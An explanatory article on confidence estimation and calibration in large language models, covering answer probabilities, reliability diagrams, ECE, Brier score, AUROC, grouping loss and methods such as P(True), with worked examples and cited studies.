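# Confidence estimation and calibration in large language models: how they differ and how they are connected

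## What confidence and calibration mean for a language model

Confidence estimation means producing a number that expresses how likely a large language model's answer is to be correct. Calibration means that these numbers match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 80% should be correct. Researchers also use "calibration" to mean adjusting the numbers until they match.

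Confidence and calibration matter because a language model's wrong answers usually look like its right ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that each get 90% of questions right. If only one has low confidence in its mistakes, its users know which answers to check, while users of the other have to check everything or nothing.

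### From next tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by assigning a probability to each possible token based on the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the context "So long and thanks for". The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

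Question answering works the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" to "Darwin". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, each taken in the context of everything before it:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × … × P(token T | question, tokens 1 to T−1)

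In the textbook's example, "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. No factor can exceed 1, so long answers tend to have small probabilities regardless of quality. If each token has probability 0.9, a two-token answer has probability 0.81 and a ten-token answer has about 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 in both cases.

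The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability that the model will produce that exact string, which can differ from the model's confidence that the answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If the model splits its probability evenly among the three, each string gets only a third, even though all of the probability is on the same city. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D).

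The probabilities also depend on how developers trained the model. They first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions, please human raters or solve tasks. The result is a post-trained model, such as the chatbots that the public uses. One common post-training technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people prefer.

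### A score for one answer, calibration for many

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 attached to an answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, write it as s(x, a), where x is the question and a is the answer. The score should approximate the probability that a is correct for x. Confidence estimation is any procedure that computes s. The score might be the answer's token probability, a percentage that the model writes out, or the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. A procedure that returned 0.99 for every answer would be a poor one, but it would still count as confidence estimation because the definition doesn't require the score to be accurate.

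Calibration is a test that the scores can pass or fail:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a share p of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), an influential study of image and text classifiers, gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. A calibrated model therefore still makes mistakes, at the rate its confidence scores imply.

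Calibration is a property of a set of answers, whereas a confidence score applies to a single answer. One wrong answer at confidence 0.8 does not show that a model is miscalibrated, since a calibrated model should get one in five answers at that confidence wrong. Whether a model is calibrated also depends on which questions are in the set. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, all at confidence 0.8. Half of them ask for well-known capitals, and the model gets 95% of those right. The other half ask for the birthdays of obscure people, and it gets 65% right. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the scores are perfectly calibrated on the full set, even though they are 15 percentage points too low for the capitals and 15 too high for the birthdays. A claim that a model is calibrated therefore needs to specify the questions it covers.

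Anyone who describes a language model as well or badly calibrated also has to specify which confidence score they mean. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated written percentages, or the reverse.

"Calibration" can mean either a property or a procedure, which causes some confusion in the literature. Hu and colleagues call the property "calibration level" and the procedures "calibration methods". A typical procedure learns a function h from held-out questions with known answers, then replaces each raw score s with h(s). "Recalibration" is a handier name for this, and it leaves "calibration" free to mean the property.

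### Reading a reliability diagram

A score can take any value between 0 and 1, so few answers in a finite test may share exactly the same score, and one cannot check the condition separately for each value. The usual solution, which Guo and colleagues describe, is to group answers with similar confidence into bins, such as ten bins each 0.1 wide, and compute the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.

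If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. When confidence is on the horizontal axis and accuracy is on the vertical axis, a point below the diagonal shows overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and a point above it shows underconfidence. Swapping the axes reverses this rule. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2024) places overconfidence above the diagonal, which is correct only if confidence is on the vertical axis.

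*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. It used the probability each model assigned to its chosen option as the confidence score. Where GPT-4's average confidence was 0.96, 93% of its answers were correct. GPT-3.5 was far more overconfident, with only 55% of its answers correct at a similar confidence.

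Models can also be underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues had base models solve grade-school math problems step by step, sampled 50 answers to each problem, and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence score. That answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality, so accuracy exceeded confidence and the points sat above the diagonal.

The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent half the test or only a handful of questions. Expected calibration error, the most common summary figure, accounts for this by weighting each bin's gap by the number of answers it holds.

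Across more than 650 evaluations of models from four families, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models answering directly, without written-out reasoning, stayed near the diagonal of these diagrams in nearly every case. Many post-trained models did not, and they typically fell below it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose from 68% for the base versions to 73% for the post-trained versions in their usual chat format. Average expected calibration error, computed over the probabilities of all four options, rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The smallest Gemma model fared worst, with its error rising from 0.06 to 0.42 while its accuracy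 improved by nearly nine percentage points.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why pretraining would produce calibrated probabilities even though calibration is not its objective. Suppose that on some group of questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, and that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would make the model better at predicting text, which is the only objective of pretraining. Pretraining should therefore make such a simple correction, provided the model can in effect work out its own confidence before it begins to answer. Training that rewards preferred answers does not create this pressure toward calibration.

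A comparison within one family of models supports this. It included a base model (Mistral-7B), a version trained further on example instructions and responses, and a version that then went through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The base model and the example-trained version, which still learned by predicting text, were both better calibrated than the preference-trained version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is one small model family, so the result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the miscalibration comes from the training objective rather than from post-training in general.

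There is less evidence about the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, but that RLHF damaged the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

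### Relative and absolute scores

Some uses of a confidence score don't require calibration. Geng and colleagues distinguish relative scores from absolute ones. A relative score only has to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, so answer i should score no higher than answer j if and only if i is no more likely to be correct than j. An absolute score has to be calibrated, so that answers scored 0.7 are correct 70% of the time.

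A model might score three answers 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 when their real chances of being correct are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. These scores rank the answers correctly, but they are poor estimates of the probabilities. Anyone who read the last score literally would be almost certain of an answer that is probably wrong.

The decision determines whether confidence scores must be calibrated or need only rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. If a hospital has enough doctors to check a tenth of a model's answers, it needs only the ranking, because it will send them the lowest-scoring tenth whatever the exact scores are. If the hospital wants to release answers unchecked only when the chance of error is under 5%, it needs scores it can read as probabilities. Researchers typically measure ranking with a statistic called AUROC, and the match between confidence and observed accuracy with expected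 calibration error.

### Why the two subjects go together

*A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats confidence estimation and calibration as two steps of one process. Black-box models are those that outsiders can use only by sending and receiving text. The estimation step assigns a confidence score to each response. The calibration step adjusts the scores to bring them closer to the observed correctness of the responses, and uses a metric to measure the remaining error. The goal is the condition given earlier, that answers with confidence p are correct a proportion p of the time.

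Their example is a model that wrongly diagnoses a rare disease with 95% confidence, when its confidence should be nearer 40% given how little it has learned about the disease. Recalibration would lower the figure. The 40% applies to a group of diagnoses, since any single diagnosis is either right or wrong. It means that about four in ten diagnoses of this sort are right when the model gives them 95% confidence.

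Xie and colleagues also say why the literature so often discusses confidence estimation and calibration together. They write that uncertainty in the model or the data influences the confidence estimate, and that calibration methods help a model recognise the limits of its knowledge. They cite Jiang et al. (2021), who adjusted the scores of question-answering models, and Shrivastava et al. (2023), who used one model's probabilities to score another model's answers. The claim about recognising limits is strong, because a function that turns 0.95 into 0.40 changes the number the user sees but not the model that produced the diagnosis.

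Confidence estimation and calibration are also connected by their definitions. Recalibration adjusts a confidence score, so confidence has to be estimated first. The estimated score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, so anyone who wants more than a ranking has to check the score's calibration and perhaps correct it.

For a long time, researchers could take confidence estimation for granted. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and its final layer uses the softmax function to convert the network's raw outputs into probabilities that sum to 1 over the list. The largest probability is the obvious confidence score, and it is available for every prediction without extra work. Researchers still had to find out whether the score was reliable. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but had an average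 confidence well above its accuracy, whereas the old network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. Findings like this led researchers to focus on recalibration, and they put comparatively little effort into working out where the score should come from.

Models that generate free text lack a ready-made confidence score because they have no fixed list of answers to spread the probability over. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 strings of just five tokens, and many of them can express the same answer, so adding up the probability of every correct phrasing is infeasible. Post-training also distorts the token probabilities, so even though they are easy to compute, they may not track correctness. Researchers therefore had to invent scores for free text before they could calibrate them, and confidence estimation became a research problem of its own.

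## Why a calibrated score can be useless and a useful score miscalibrated

Calibration alone is a weak test of a confidence score. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. A score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers are correct, but it does not help a user find the four mistakes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use a constant score of 0.6 to make this point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Such a score lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

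Calibration and discrimination can come apart in either direction. Consider three scores for the same ten answers:

- Score A gives 0.6 to every answer.
- Score B gives 0.99 to the six right answers and 0.90 to the four wrong ones.
- Score C gives 0.8 to five answers, of which four are right, and 0.4 to the other five, of which two are right.

Score B is badly overconfident because it assigns a 90% chance of being correct to answers that are all wrong. But anyone who noticed this pattern could use the score to identify every mistake.

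### Four measures

In the formulas below, n is the number of answers, sᵢ is the confidence score of answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

Written as a formula, with n_b for the number of answers in bin b, expected calibration error (ECE) is:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

If each distinct confidence value gets its own bin, score A has one bin, in which confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Score C has two bins, and confidence matches accuracy in both, so its ECE is also 0. Score B's ECE is 0.6 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.90| = 0.366.

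The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

For score A this is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.324 for score B and 0.20 for score C, where lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected result. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected squared error is 0.24 for a confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 for a confidence of 1.

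AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(s_correct > s_incorrect) + ½ × P(s_correct = s_incorrect)

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Under score A every pair is tied, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Under score B the right answer scores higher in every pair, so AUROC is 1. Under score C the right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71, counting each tie as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that inflates all its confidence scores by the same amount keeps the same AUROC.

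Coverage AUC also measures ranking, but in terms of accuracy. It takes the most confident share of the answers, computes their accuracy, and averages this over every share from 0 to 1. Shrivastava et al. (2023) call it simply AUC. For a finite set of answers:

Coverage AUC = (1/n) × Σ (accuracy on the k most confident answers), for k = 1 to n

With ties broken at random, the expected coverage AUC is 0.60 for score A, 0.89 for score B and 0.73 for score C. Score B falls short of 1 despite its perfect ranking because the larger shares must include some wrong answers. Coverage AUC therefore rises with both a model's accuracy and the quality of its ranking, so comparing it across models mixes the two.

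| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Coverage AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.366 | 0.324 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| C | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

ECE can't tell A from C, and AUROC puts B far ahead of both. The Brier score prefers C, then A, then B.

### What the Brier score is made of

The Brier score's preference makes more sense once it is split into parts. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, which catalogues 82 such metrics, gives the standard split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is a confusing name for a quantity that is better when it is lower, so "miscalibration" is used here, and "base-rate variance" replaces "uncertainty". Let g index the groups of answers that share a score, with s_g the score, a_g the accuracy within the group, and a the overall accuracy. Then:

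Brier = Σ (n_g / n) × (s_g − a_g)² − Σ (n_g / n) × (a_g − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term, miscalibration, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second, resolution, measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. The third, base-rate variance, depends only on the fraction of answers that are right and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three scores.

| Score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate variance | Brier |
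|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.324 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.200 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, because it gives every answer the same value. Score B has the maximum possible resolution, but its miscalibration adds more to its Brier score than the resolution removes. Recalibration could map score B's 0.99 to 1 and its 0.90 to 0, which would reduce its Brier score to zero. No such mapping can help score A, since answers with the same value would still share a value afterward.

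Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, suggest dividing the Brier score by the base-rate variance, which is the Brier score of the best constant score. This gives 1.00 for A, 1.35 for B and 0.83 for C. A value above 1 means that the scores, taken at face value, are worse than having no information about individual answers.

Lane explains that this split of the Brier score works only when many answers share a score, as when human forecasters say 10% or 20%. Computed probabilities may be different for every answer. Each group then contains a single answer, so resolution equals base-rate variance, the two cancel, and the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration. Researchers have to bin such scores or fit a smooth curve to them before the split is informative.

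### Grouping loss

A score with good calibration and some resolution can still be far off for individual answers. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, give the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The classifier is calibrated for this group, but everyone in one half of it might have cancer, against only 20% in the other half. The score would then be 40 percentage points too low for the first half and 40 too high for the second. ECE misses these errors because it compares the group's average score with its overall cancer rate, and both are 60%.

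The loss from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities is called grouping loss. To define it, let s be an answer's score, c the share of correct answers among all those with that score, and q the answer's own chance of being correct. The expected Brier score is then the average of three terms:

(s − c)² + (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first is miscalibration again, the second is grouping loss, and the third is the irreducible loss that would remain even if the score always equalled q. In the cancer example, the two parts must be equal in size for the overall rate to be 60%. Miscalibration is 0 and grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. Irreducible loss is 0.08, the average of 0 for the first part and 0.16 for the second. The total is 0.24, the same as A's Brier score.

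Nobody can observe q for a single question, and Ferrer and Ramos consider the "true distribution" behind it ill-defined. Researchers can, however, divide answers with the same score into subgroups and compare the subgroups' accuracy. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the spread between subgroups gives a lower bound on grouping loss, since the chance of a correct answer may also vary within each subgroup. In the earlier example, capitals and birthdays had the same confidence but accuracies of 95% and 65%, so grouping loss is at least 0.15², or 0.0225, although ECE is 0.

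Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found the same problem in language models. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored each answer by how well it agreed with the model's other answers to the same question. The reliability curve for the full set ran close to the diagonal, but when they divided the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Answers about well-known people also tended to be better calibrated than answers about obscure ones.

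Recalibration does not reliably fix this. On questions about who composed a piece of music, isotonic regression, a standard correction, removed over 99% of the miscalibration in LLaMA-7B's agreement scores but nearly doubled the estimated grouping loss. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it gives the same score to answers that previously had different ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that merging scores like this can never reduce true grouping loss and may increase it. Chen and colleagues reduced the estimate to a fifth of its original value by sorting the questions into eight groups and correcting each separately.

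### Which decisions need which property

Like the hospital described earlier, a company that can have a person check only one answer in ten just needs a ranking. Score B is the most useful here, even though it is badly miscalibrated, because its lowest-scoring answer is certain to be a mistake. With score C, the lowest-scoring answer has a 60% chance of being a mistake. Score A is the least useful, even though it is perfectly calibrated, because the company has to pick an answer at random, which gives a 40% chance of finding a mistake.

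A company that can check as many answers as it likes must instead weigh the cost of checking against the cost of a mistake. Suppose releasing a wrong answer costs $10, and a check costs $3 and always catches the error. If an answer has probability p of being right, releasing it has an expected cost of $10 × (1 − p), which is below $3 only if p is above 0.7. The company should release answers with a confidence above 0.7 and check the rest, provided it can read the scores as probabilities.

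Under this rule, the company using score A sends all ten answers to be checked, which costs $30. With score C, it releases five answers, one of them wrong, and sends five to be checked, for $25. With score B, it releases all ten, including four mistakes, for $40. Score B contains the information needed to do much better, since releasing only the answers at 0.99 and checking the rest would cost $12, but the company can't use that information by taking the numbers literally.

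Miscalibration does no harm if every score still falls on the correct side of the threshold. If a check cost only 50 cents, the threshold would be 0.95. A user of score B would then release the six right answers and check the four wrong ones, for $2. A user of either calibrated score, A or C, would check all ten, for $5. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a score to be useful. Calibration guarantees that a user who treats the scores as probabilities will make the best decisions that those scores allow, whatever the costs. Those decisions will still be poor if the scores contain little information.

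A company could also find a good threshold for score B by trying several on questions with known answers. That requires only a good ranking, but the company would have to do it again whenever its costs changed. Like calibration, the Brier score is useful because it isn't tied to one set of costs. Ferrer and Ramos show that proper scoring rules can be written as weighted averages of the costs of such decisions over all possible trade-offs. A low Brier score therefore indicates that a confidence score works well across many uses, even if another score is better for one particular use.

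Even a well-calibrated model is of limited use if its scores don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones well. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a 25% error rate, matching the data to a reliability diagram published by Nakkiran and colleagues. The simulated scores were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. That share would still be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. In the studies of factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

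The exact percentages depend on the shape of the simulated data as well as on AUROC. Score C, for example, also has an AUROC of 0.71 but can't reach a 5% error rate, because one in five of its most confident answers is wrong. Even so, perfect calibration would not have prevented this loss in the simulated model.

### Objections to ECE, and replies

ECE is the most widely used calibration measure and also the most criticised. One criticism is that it depends on how confidence scores are binned. With ten bins of equal width, 0.90 lies on a boundary, and score B's ECE depends on which bin it is put in. If it shares a bin with 0.99, the average confidence in that bin is 0.954, the accuracy is 0.6, and ECE drops from 0.366 to 0.354 because the slight underconfidence on the right answers offsets some of the overconfidence on the wrong ones.

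Any number of bins is a compromise between two problems, which are worst at the extremes. With a single bin, ECE compares only average confidence with overall accuracy. With one bin per answer, even the perfectly calibrated score A gets an ECE of 0.48, because the accuracy in each bin is either 0% or 100%, never 60%.

The problem is severe for percentages that models write out, because these cluster on a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU and found that most of its stated confidence fell on values such as 90, 95 and 100. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the model's ECE by about 13% in relative terms.

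Defenders of ECE reply that the choice of bins rarely changes the conclusion. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared calibration across languages using between 5 and 25 bins. Calibration was much worse outside English for every number of bins, and with ten or more, the non-English ECE of the LLaMA-3 model stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) chooses the number of bins more carefully, adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. The objection about bin choice seems decisive when differences between models are small, but weak when they are large. For example, a 13% shift couldn't account for the rise from 0.06 to 0.22 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured after post-training.

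More seriously, a worthless score can get an excellent ECE. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, studied a system that searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer from the passages it finds. On the Natural Questions dataset, its raw confidence had an ECE of 0.304. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, reduced this to 0.047. But giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on a separate set of questions, produced an even lower ECE of 0.020.

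Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, did the same with a modern image classifier, replacing its confidence scores with a constant. The constant had an ECE of 0.0018, compared with 0.026 for temperature scaling and 0.094 for the unmodified scores. The classifier's predictions and accuracy didn't change, so a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would have presented the constant as the best method. However, the Brier score worsened, rising from 0.227 to 0.275. Chidambaram and Ge note that several influential papers reported only accuracy and ECE, including the work of Jiang et al. on question answering.

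Si and colleagues proposed a replacement, the macro-average calibration error (MacroCE). It has no bins and gives right and wrong answers equal weight:

MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − s over the right answers + average of s over the wrong answers)

Any constant score gets a MacroCE of exactly 0.5, so the trick no longer works. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates the difference between ECE and MacroCE with two answers, a wrong one at confidence 1 and a right one at confidence 0. If both are in the same bin, ECE is 0 and MacroCE is 1. This example makes ECE look worse than it is, because scores of 0 and 1 would share a bin only if there were just one bin. With the usual ten bins, ECE would also be 1.

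Si and colleagues also tested the measures on people. Twenty annotators, five in each of four conditions, judged whether the system's answers to 100 questions were right. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.46 without confidence scores and 0.54 with temperature-scaled ones. It rose to 0.58 with a method that gave an answer a confidence of 1 if enough versions of the model saved during training agreed on it, and 0 otherwise. This method had the best MacroCE, but its ECE of 0.331 was far worse than that of temperature scaling. The study is small, and its task suits MacroCE because a score of 1 or 0 works well for people who only have to say "right" or "wrong". Someone weighing a 10% risk of a serious error would need a finer-grained score.

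MacroCE has a deeper flaw: it rewards exaggerated scores. It falls when a score moves to 1 for any answer whose chance of being right is above the overall accuracy, or to 0 for any answer whose chance is below it. Score C has a MacroCE of 0.417. Replacing its 0.8 with 1 and its 0.4 with 0 improves this to 0.292, even though one in five of the answers now scored 1 is wrong. The Brier score worsens from 0.20 to 0.30. Lane reports that an earlier review classed mean absolute error, on which MacroCE is built, as "bad" and not worth reporting. Si and colleagues themselves accept that some applications need middling scores to convey real uncertainty. MacroCE is better understood as a measure of how sharply a score separates right answers from wrong ones than as a measure of calibration.

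Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should not be used to judge a finished system. If one system has a lower ECE and another has a lower error rate, those two figures don't show which system is better, but a proper scoring rule does. They would use calibration measures only during development, to diagnose how much recalibration could improve the system.

Defenders of ECE usually argue that it is easy to interpret. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, acknowledges that ECE can be gamed and is not a proper scoring rule, but describes its values as more intuitive. An ECE of 0.22 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 22 percentage points on average, whereas a Brier score of 0.20 is hard to interpret without knowing the base-rate variance. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also keeps ECE because it is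 interpretable and allows comparison with earlier work, but warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. This problem matters more as models become more accurate. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.02, but its scores are useless for finding the 3% of answers that are wrong.

The Brier score can mislead too, because its base-rate variance term shrinks as accuracy approaches 0 or 1. This makes Brier scores hard to compare across tests of very different difficulty. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, LLaMA-3's results in Chinese had the worst ECE of any language, at 0.42, but nearly the best Brier score outside English. The paper attributes this to a collapse in the model's performance in Chinese, and advises against interpreting calibration measures when accuracy is no better than chance. For most purposes,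 it is sensible to report ECE alongside AUROC or the Brier score, because giving every answer the same confidence can produce a perfect ECE but not a perfect AUROC or Brier score.

### How often the two properties separate in practice

Real language models can resemble score B. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes models with strong discrimination and high ECE, whose confidence stays near 0 when accuracy is low and jumps to nearly 1 once accuracy passes a threshold.

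The broadest evidence comes from *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which tested 80 models, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions. A single prompt asked each model to reason briefly, choose an option, hedge its wording if it was unsure, and state its confidence from 0 to 100. Each response yielded up to three scores: the length-adjusted probability of its tokens, the stated percentage, and a hedging score. For the hedging score, a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, read the response with the percentage removed and rated how certain it sounded. Tao and colleagues computed AUROC and ten-bin ECE for each score.

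They also ranked the models by ECE and by AUROC, and report that the correlation between the two was generally low, and close to zero for the hedging score. For example, Phi-4-reasoning had a good hedging ECE of 0.064 but an AUROC of only 0.601. The smallest Qwen3 model in its reasoning mode had a poor ECE of 0.389 but one of the highest AUROCs in the study, 0.793.

The results for the Qwen3 family without reasoning mode show that the pattern depends on the score:

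| Qwen3 model | Stated percentage: ECE | Stated percentage: AUROC | Hedging: ECE | Hedging: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.663 | 0.526 | 0.356 | 0.763 |
| 1.7B | 0.499 | 0.584 | 0.337 | 0.778 |
| 4B | 0.370 | 0.691 | 0.328 | 0.743 |
| 8B | 0.320 | 0.712 | 0.299 | 0.732 |
| 14B | 0.266 | 0.704 | 0.247 | 0.723 |
| 32B | 0.228 | 0.689 | 0.218 | 0.705 |

When models state their confidence as a percentage, calibration and ranking both improve with size up to 8 billion parameters, after which ranking gets slightly worse. When they express it by hedging, calibration improves with each increase in size, but ranking mostly gets worse.

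Tao and colleagues explain that part of the hedging result is an artefact. Small models often ignored the instructions or gave garbled responses. The judge rated these as highly uncertain, and most of them were wrong, so the hedging score ranked the answers well by detecting these failed responses. Tao and colleagues also dropped responses when they could not extract both an answer and a confidence score. This removed 17% of responses on average, and as many as 5,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model. The near-zero correlation for hedging is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

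Token probabilities are a clearer example. According to the paper's text, post-training improved both ECE and AUROC for all three scores, but in its results table, the ECE of token probabilities was worse after post-training in all six Qwen3 models with both a base and a post-trained version. This fits the damage that other studies have found. AUROC improved in five of the six. For the 30-billion-parameter model, ECE rose slightly, from 0.253 to 0.269, while AUROC rose from 0.558, barely better than guessing, to 0.733. Someone who looked only at calibration would have preferred the base model, even though its token probabilities were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

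## How a confidence score is obtained

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who painted *The Night Watch*, and it correctly answers "Rembrandt van Rijn". There are at least five ways to assign a confidence score to that answer, and they can give very different scores. The numbers in this example are invented.

The methods need different degrees of access to the model, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access provides only text. Gray-box access adds token probabilities or similar signals. White-box access includes the model's internal activations, which usually means running the model on one's own machines.

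### Answer probability

Say the answer has three tokens, and the model gave "Rembrandt" a probability of 0.60, "van" 0.50 and "Rijn" 0.99. Their product is 0.30, or 0.67 after the length correction described earlier, which programs usually compute by averaging logarithms:

Confidence = exp((1/T) × Σ log P(token t | question, earlier tokens))

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses the average without taking its exponential. This makes the score negative but doesn't change how answers rank.

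Both numbers partly reflect wording, as with the different ways of answering "Paris", since the 0.50 for "van" only concerns whether the model goes on to give the full name. The length correction can also let predictable tokens mask a doubtful one. If a 20-token sentence contains 19 tokens at 0.99 and a wrong name at 0.30, its corrected score is 0.93. Kang and colleagues describe refinements such as MARS, which gives more weight to the tokens that answer the question.

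The score also depends on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers from five open models on four datasets fixed and changed only the context in which they read the token probabilities. The length-corrected probability averaged 0.149, with an AUROC of 0.568, when the answers followed a bare question. It averaged 0.732, with an AUROC of 0.757, when the same answers followed the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

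The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it looked better than token probability in one context and worse in the other. Which method was better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the shift came from the instruction to give a short guess, probably because a chat model given only the question tends to start a full sentence. This makes a lone name improbable even when the model is highly confident about the painter.

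### P(True)

To compute P(True), a program shows the model the question and its proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. It then reads the probabilities of the two options as the next token. If A gets 0.72, B gets 0.18 and other tokens share the remaining 0.10:

P(True) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80

Some researchers skip the division and use 0.72. If token probabilities are unavailable, one can ask the same question many times and count how often the model replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes this variant. Whether the answer includes "van Rijn" matters much less here, because the model is judging a claim instead of choosing how to word it.

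This method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They first tested four base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed lettered options and the model had to pick a letter, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including one built around common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

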